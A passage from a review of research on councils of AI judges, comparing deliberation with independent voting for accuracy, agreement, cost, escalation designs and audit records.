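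Among copies of the same model, a correct minority was more likely to give in than a mistaken one. Among different models, a mistaken minority was more likely to give in, although this reversal is statistically clear only with seven judges. Across all judges, the diverse seven-judge councils had a correction rate of about 27% and a loss rate of about 9%, a ratio of three to one, which is well above the 1.4 they needed to break even. Councils of seven copies had a correction rate of about 7% and a loss rate of about 13%.

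This is the strongest result for deliberation among these experiments, but it has several weaknesses. The judges' mistakes were artificial. A judge that overlooks a bug will often see it once someone points it out, whereas a judge instructed to believe something false has a reason to resist good arguments. Models also differ in how faithfully they follow such instructions. The false-belief judges in the diverse councils followed theirs least, which is why those councils started near 60% instead of 50%. Their errors may have been easier to correct for that reason, whether or not different models bring useful new perspectives. The homogeneous councils also had no demographic profiles, which further complicates the comparison.

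The 6-point gain from deliberation was also measured from a low starting point. Reading the debate had lowered the accuracy of the diverse seven-judge councils by 3 points, so half of the gain only made up for that loss.

Most importantly, Carro and colleagues never had diverse panels vote. The 64.29% is the average accuracy of individual judges, and a majority can be more accurate than its average member. If seven judges are each right 58.26% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 68% of the time. The real judges' errors were not independent, so a vote would probably have been less accurate than that, but it might still have matched the result of the deliberation with much less effort.

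#### When the judges were people

Discussion did not make the human judges more accurate either, although they had real beliefs and were not instructed to hold false ones. In one part of the experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the debate in a text chat for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 62.99% before the discussion and 62.20% after. Of 127 people, six switched from the wrong statement to the right one and seven switched from right to wrong. Their average confidence still rose from about 66 to 71 out of 100.

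To study voting, the researchers later put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their verdicts. The majority was right in 43.06% of groups before the debate and 62.50% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.83% and 65.28%. The paper describes voting as the protocol with the largest gains, but those gains reflect what people learned from reading the debate. Voting (62.50%) and discussion (62.20%) ended with almost the same accuracy, and 72 groups are too few to tell which is better.

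People's verdicts were right 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85, compared with about 61% of the time overall. The models' confidence instead mostly followed the beliefs the researchers had given them. Judges with a false belief were less confident when they chose the true statement than when they chose the false one, so weighting their votes by confidence gave more weight to their mistakes.

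In a mixed version, each person deliberated with two models that argued for opposite statements. The people's accuracy rose from 54.29% to 57.14%, which is within the range of chance.

### A weak judge paired with a strong one

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports the largest changes. Two judges compared responses from LLMBar and then exchanged up to three rounds of rebuttals. Pairing Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, with one of three much stronger judges raised accuracy by 29 to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. Pairing Qwen3-4B with the stronger GLM-5.1 raised it by 24 points, to 89.7%. Pairs from the same family and pairs of top models gained only 0.5 to 5 points.

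Weak judges may have learned from strong ones, but a fault in the record-keeping could also produce gains like these. If the software couldn't read a judge's first reply, it recorded a preference for response A. If it couldn't read a later reply, it kept the previous verdict. If a strong judge's first reply was unreadable, its recorded verdict would be no better than chance. The judge would then seem to improve once the software could read a later reply, even if the other judge's arguments had made no difference. Yang and colleagues saved the verdicts but not the replies, and they didn't record which replies the software had failed to read, so nobody can tell how often this happened. They present the experiment as a case for better records, not as evidence that deliberation works.

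Even if every change was real, the council did no better than its stronger member. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on LLMBar alone, slightly more than the 89.7% it reached with Qwen3-4B. A developer who had both models could have used just GLM-5.1. In Reitich's arithmetic experiment, discussion similarly raised a weak model roughly to the level of the strong one.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from which models were on the council. Copies of one model tend to catch and miss the same things, so discussion gives them less new information. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, discussion among copies added 0.3 points on average and didn't help the copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Councils of different models did better after discussion. Zhang and colleagues found the same on question answering, where discussion among five different models beat a majority vote on five of six tasks.

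Carro and colleagues also review earlier work on groups of models that answer questions, which had mixed results. ReConcile, a system in which different models hold a round-table discussion, beat earlier single-model and multi-model methods by up to 11.4%. But Kaushal and Singh found that their best single baseline far outperformed every form of deliberation they tried.

The strength of the judges matters too, although these experiments don't isolate it. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained from discussion on all six datasets, while two of the three small models did worse on average. A stronger judge is probably better at checking an objection before accepting it. But strong judges don't always gain from discussion. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing when half of them had false beliefs and none could look up the facts.

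Choosing a better judge can also matter more than choosing between a vote and a discussion. On LLMBar, seven copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 81.8% after discussion, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is twice as large as Gemini's gain from discussion.

The rule for ending a discussion explains some of the worst results. Hu and colleagues encouraged agreement by ending the discussion once it was reached, but otherwise let the majority decide. Carro and colleagues required agreement and counted a failure to agree as an error. The effect of aiming for consensus may also depend on the task. Carro and colleagues summarise a study by Kaesberg and colleagues in which voting improved performance by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while consensus improved it by 2.8% on knowledge tasks.

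Finally, the experiments measured different things. Hu and colleagues scored the majority's verdict, Carro and colleagues mostly scored individual judges, and Feng and colleagues scored self-contradiction. Discussion could make the average judge more accurate without improving the majority's verdict. It could also make verdicts less consistent while barely changing their accuracy. A 162% increase in inconsistency therefore does not contradict a 6-point gain in accuracy.

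None of these four studies had different, capable models grade ordinary outputs and compared their vote before and after discussion. This is the comparison a developer would need most, because diverse councils of strong judges are the most likely to benefit from discussion.

| Study | Judges | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Seven copies of one model, four models tested | Six datasets, mostly choosing the better response | Accuracy of the majority | Discussion ahead of the vote in 15 of 22 tests; changes from −7.8 to +4.1 points |
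| Feng and colleagues, panels | Three different models, no discussion | Comparing answers to 650 questions | Self-contradiction | 2–15% less than the best member |
| Feng and colleagues, ChatEval | One model in three roles | The same | Self-contradiction | 45–162% more than a lone judge, but 14–20% less for one model on hard pairs |
| Carro and colleagues, forced consensus | Three copies, some with false beliefs | Choosing the true statement after a debate | Accuracy of the group | Fell from 48.96% to 44.04% |
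| Carro and colleagues, free to differ | Seven judges, some with false beliefs | The same | Average accuracy of the judges | Rose from 58.26% to 64.29% in diverse councils; no clear change for copies |
| Carro and colleagues, people | Groups of two to four people | The same | Average accuracy of the people | 62.99% before discussion and 62.20% after |
| Yang and colleagues | Pairs of models | Choosing the better response on LLMBar | Accuracy, first round to final decision | Up 24 to 32 points for weak–strong pairs, with no way to confirm the cause |

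## What agreement means after discussion, and what deliberation costs

Even when discussion makes a council more accurate, it usually leaves the judges in agreement, so their agreement no longer shows which verdicts to trust. They may also agree on questions where people reasonably differ, and every round takes time and money.

### What a split first vote is worth

When judges vote separately, a split vote is a sign that the item is hard. On Kohli's MNLI items, the panel was right 91% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63% of the time when they didn't. A developer could accept the unanimous verdicts and have a person check the others.

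Suppose the same judges discussed every item until they agreed, and their accuracy rose from 72% to 75%. Every verdict would then be unanimous, and only 75% would be right. The council would make fewer mistakes than the panel, but the developer could no longer tell which verdicts to check.

Real councils come close to this. When Hu and colleagues had seven copies of a model discuss JudgeBench items, the copies were usually either all correct or all wrong within two rounds. Shu tested a council of seven different models, whose first verdicts were unanimous on only 25% of 600 programs, but almost no disagreement remained after one exchange.

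*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examines where such agreement comes from. When groups of three agents moved from a two-to-one split to unanimity, they settled on the majority's initial answer on 73–83% of questions. This was also the most common way they became unanimously wrong. After twelve rounds, 94–99% of initially divided groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the agents reconsidered alone. Shu's judges, by contrast, converged mostly because they reconsidered, so the effect of discussion seems to depend on the task and the models.

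When discussion removes disagreement, it also makes outside checks less useful. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the program. On the first votes, this changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 cases, always for the better. After one, two or three rounds of discussion, it changed none, because no vote was close enough for one judge to matter. The effect was small, and the 8 cases involved only two programs, but it suggests running such checks before the judges talk.

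A council should therefore keep its first verdicts and report them next to the final one. A reader learns much more from "fail, 5–0, after a first vote of 2–3" than from "fail, 5–0". Five judges who agree after a discussion are not five separate pieces of evidence, so Carro and colleagues treated each group that had deliberated together as a single unit in their statistical tests.

First votes are an imperfect guide too. In *EviDial* (2026), five judges labelled the evidence in 587 transcripts and agreed unanimously 73.1% of the time, but by one measure, based on the correlation between their labels, they supplied only as much information as 1.4 independent raters. That measure also counts agreement on correct labels. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had models predict the results of A/B tests, with 16 votes per model. Even when two models' votes were all unanimous, their kappa with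 the actual results was only 0.39. A unanimous vote is therefore a weaker reason to skip checking an item than a split vote is to check it.

### Two councils, the same items

If a council's agreement reflects the quality of the items, a second council should reach the same verdicts. But the second council may agree just as strongly on different verdicts if agreement depends on which judge speaks first or most firmly.

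Suppose an essay is so close to the pass mark that each judge has an even chance of passing it. Two panels of five that vote independently will contradict each other half the time, but most of their votes will be 3–2, which shows that the essay is borderline. If each panel instead talks until it agrees, the two will still contradict each other half the time, but every vote will be 5–0, and only comparing the panels would reveal that the essay is borderline.

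Grant review provides the best evidence on this. For *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recruited 42 experienced reviewers for four panels modelled on those of the US National Institutes of Health. The panels scored applications from the same pool of 25, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9. Three reviewers on a panel scored each application alone, and the panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications.

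The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative when raters agree less than chance would predict.

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| The same reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Everyone on the panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

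Discussion made the members of each panel agree much more with one another, but the panels agreed less with each other. Part of that drop may be an artifact, because alpha tends to fall when it is calculated only on the better applications, whose scores are close together. Comparing the same 12 applications before and after discussion avoids this problem. On those applications, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points, an increase just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

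Two of the panels that discussed one application started with the same average score, 3.0, but ended with different ones. One panel's reviewers still averaged 3.0 after the discussion. In the other panel, all three reviewers announced a 4, and the chair remarked that this was a very high score for an application with such serious concerns. All three immediately changed their scores to 5.

Pier and colleagues also describe a Finnish study by Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), which randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that scored the same 65 applications. Discussion did not make the scores more reliable in that study either. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that European reviewers agreed closely both before and after their consensus meetings. But only one small group, usually three experts, reviewed each proposal, so the study can't show whether a second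 group would have agreed.

Participants are poorly placed to notice the problem, because a reviewer normally sees only one panel's discussion of an application. In *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020) found that reviewers thought well of their discussions, including for clarifying differences of opinion.

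A developer can run the same test on AI judges. Two councils grade the same sample without seeing each other's reasons, and the developer measures how often verdicts match within each council and between the two, before and after discussion. If agreement rises within the councils but not between them, discussion is producing a consensus that another council wouldn't share. Matching verdicts show only that the councils are reliable, not that they are correct, because councils built from the same models will make many of the same mistakes. Using different models in the second council makes the test stricter.

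### When to report a spread of verdicts

On questions of taste or value, such as who was to blame in the Reddit quarrels, discussion can hide a real difference of opinion without correcting any error.

Many items mix facts with values. Suppose a user describes a bereavement and asks what paperwork to do first, and a model replies with a short list and no condolences. Three judges approve of the reply and two find it cold. Discussion can settle whether the list is right and whether the user asked for brevity, because any judge can check both, but it can't settle how much warmth matters compared with brevity. The council could discuss the checkable points, have each judge vote privately on tone, and report "accurate, 5–0; appropriate in tone, 3–2".

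The spread of the judges' verdicts is more informative than a single verdict when the criterion is a matter of preference, when the people who wrote the reference labels disagreed, or when the judges no longer dispute any facts but still disagree. If a training pipeline needs one number, the developer can use the share of judges who approved, which preserves more information about the disagreement than a majority verdict does.

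However, disagreement among AI judges is not a substitute for disagreement among people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two human annotators who compared research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time, while two AI judges did so 82% of the time. The human annotators directly contradicted each other on only 10% of comparisons, so most of their disagreement was apparently about whether either idea was better. An AI panel would have made those comparisons look more settled than people found them.

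Some gaps between AI judges and people reflect more than a difference in taste. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared how experts and two AI judges assessed the quality of literature reviews. The experts agreed with one another 86% of the time on overall usefulness, so they shared a standard. The two AI judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, including those where they matched the experts poorly. The paper suggests that both judges gave too much weight to polish.

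Judges may also disagree because the rubric is vague. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting it helps, using five judges from three companies. They found the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them, without using any human labels. On news summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, while rewriting an equal number of other clauses had a much smaller effect. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and dialogues, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that the researchers had set in advance.

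The rewritten clauses apparently led the judges to a shared reading that was no closer to the experts' view. Discussion could do the same, so when agreement rises, a developer still needs human labels to find out whether the judges have improved.

### What two rounds cost

Most of the cost of deliberation comes from rereading. Providers charge by the token, a word fragment that models read or write. Suppose five judges grade a 3,000-token item and each writes 300 tokens of reasons. Then, in each of two rounds, every judge rereads the item and everything the council has written so far, and writes another 300 tokens.

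| Stage | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First verdicts: 5 × 3,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Round 1: 5 × (3,000 + 1,500) | 22,500 | 1,500 |
| Round 2: 5 × (3,000 + 3,000) | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| Total for the council | 67,500 | 4,500 |

An independent panel whose judges write reasons uses only the tokens in the first row. The council uses 4.5 times as many input tokens and three times as many output tokens. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the council costs four times as much as the panel. It is also slower, because the judges need three calls in sequence instead of one.

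For $k$ judges, an item of $T$ tokens, reasons of $r$ tokens and $R$ rounds, the total input is

$$k\left[(R+1)\,T + \frac{R(R+1)}{2}\,k\,r\right]$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of judges, because each judge reads what all of them wrote. With ten judges instead of five, input rises from 67,500 tokens to 180,000. The term also grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, so stopping early saves many tokens. A single round among five judges takes 37,500 tokens in total, including the first verdicts. Some providers charge less for text that a model has recently read, which would reduce the cost of rereading the item.

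The most common way to save tokens is to discuss only the items on which the first vote was split. If those make up 25% of all items, average input falls to 15,000 + 0.25 × 52,500, or about 28,000 tokens, and average output falls to 2,250. That share is close to the 27% of labels on which the *EviDial* judges disagreed. In Shu's council, though, the first vote was split on 75% of the programs, and at that rate average input would be about 54,000 tokens.

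Discussing only the split items misses every item that the judges unanimously got wrong. If 750 of 1,000 items get a unanimous first vote, and unanimous and split votes are as accurate as they were on Kohli's MNLI items, the panel makes about 92 mistakes on the 250 split items and 68 on the unanimous ones. More than 40% of its mistakes are then never discussed, and even if discussion corrected all the others, accuracy would be only about 93%.

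Discussing the unanimous items as well might not help much, since no judge would begin with an objection. The money is better spent checking a random 5% of them with a person, a test or a search tool. In this example, that sample would be about 38 items, including three or four mistakes. It is large enough to reveal a serious problem but too small to measure the error rate precisely, so the developer would have to combine results from many batches.

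### Calling another judge only when needed

Some cheaper designs keep the extra judge but drop the discussion. In *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, were given a reference answer and marked other answers as true or false. When the two models disagreed, GPT-3.5 Turbo cast the deciding vote without seeing their reasons.

Two matching votes decide a majority of three, so this method always gives the same result as asking all three judges. Over 7,500 answers, the third judge had to vote only 1,318 times, at an estimated cost of $0.59. In all 16 combinations of answering model and dataset reported in the main comparison, the combined verdict agreed with the majority of three human annotators better than any of the five single judges did. Its kappa ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

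Those results come from an easier task than most grading, because the judges could compare each answer with a correct one. The two primary judges also disagreed much more often on some material, up to 44% of the time on questions about recent events. When both made the same mistake, the third judge never saw the answer.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a judge's confidence, instead of disagreement between judges, to decide when to call a stronger model. A cheap model judges first, and if its confidence is too low, a stronger one takes over. If no model's confidence is high enough, the system gives no verdict.

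To measure confidence, the researchers prompt one model several times, each time with a few example preferences from a different human annotator. They then average the probabilities the model gives each verdict. Confidence is low when these simulated annotators disagree.

The method sets the confidence threshold using a few hundred items with human labels. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, as long as the 90% upper confidence bound on the judge's rate of disagreement with people stays below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 10%. At one threshold, the judge's confidence meets the threshold on 200 items, and it disagrees with people on 10 of them (5%). The upper bound is just under 8%, so the method continues. At a lower threshold, the judge disagrees on 24 of 300 (8%). The upper bound is just over 10%, so the method goes back to the previous threshold.

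With a target of 90% agreement on summaries of Reddit posts, the system judged 55.7% of items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 Turbo judged every item and never met the target. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, the system exceeded 80% agreement while judging 79.1% of items, and the two cheaper models judged 88.1% of those.

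The guarantee applies only to items like the labelled ones, and someone still has to deal with the items that get no verdict. But the method can flag a doubtful item even when several judges would have agreed on it. It also tended to withhold verdicts on comparisons that people found subjective, where a spread of verdicts is most useful.

### One judge trained on discussions

In *JudgePanel*, a study from Amazon, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to get the benefit of a discussion from a single model. They had a council of large models compare pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, discuss their disagreements and, if necessary, leave the decision to a final judge. They kept about 8,500 records in which the council's verdict matched the human label, and used them to train Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to write out such a discussion before giving a verdict.

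Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct verdicts, useful changes of position, efficient discussions and the right format. The efficiency reward penalized a discussion most heavily when it turned a correct first majority into a wrong verdict. The training also automatically shifted weight toward whichever rewards were furthest below their targets.

The table gives accuracy in percent on four sets of comparisons. The adapted version had extra training on 200 to 500 labelled examples related to each set.

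| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 42.9 |
| JudgePanel | 74.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 45.6 |
| JudgePanel, adapted | 77.9 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 46.7 |
| Council of large models | not given | 94.5 | not given | 46.3 |

JudgePanel came within about three points of the council on RewardBench and one point on PPE. It judged 100 items in 1.5 minutes, compared with 2.9 for the council, and had about a twentieth as many parameters.

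The study also offers some evidence that the discussions themselves were useful. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained one version of the model on records of separate evaluations and a majority vote, and another version of the same model on records of discussions. The version trained on discussions scored 89.5% on RewardBench and 83.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 88.5% and 78.6% for the other version.

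However, one model writes all the speakers' parts, so they have the same knowledge and blind spots. A split among them is much weaker evidence of a hard item than a split among different models that voted independently. The method also needs a real council to produce training records for each subject, so it makes most sense for a developer who has many similar items to grade.

### Records that make a council auditable

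Yang and colleagues couldn't tell how much of their judges' apparent gain came from discussion, because they hadn't saved the full replies. They propose a minimal audit trail to prevent this. For a council, it would include:

- every judge's full reply in every round, the verdict that the software extracted, and whether the extraction succeeded
- what the software does with an unreadable reply
- how many items the council judged, how many produced readable verdicts, and how ties counted
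- how often verdicts change when two answers swap places or one gets harmless padding
- the error correlation between the judges, as well as their number
- tests that compare methods on the same items, with margins of error

Knowing the number of judges is of little use without knowing how correlated their errors are. When Yang and colleagues took five votes from Qwen3-1.7B instead of one, accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the votes were wrong on nearly the same items.

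*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) has a longer checklist for rerunning an experiment. It adds exact model versions and access dates, full prompts, randomness settings, rules for retrying failed calls, the code that combines the verdicts, each judge's stated confidence and the speaking order. A council that shows its judges only summaries or selected replies should also record what each judge saw before each verdict. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether a judge rejected an objection or never saw it.

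Format failures can look like a weakness in the model. Han and Kim replaced one of their planned judges, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, after its replies failed a format check. They later found that the provider's bulk-processing system had not enforced the required format. In the main experiment they tracked every failure, and after one retry only 27 of 129,770 replies were still unreadable.
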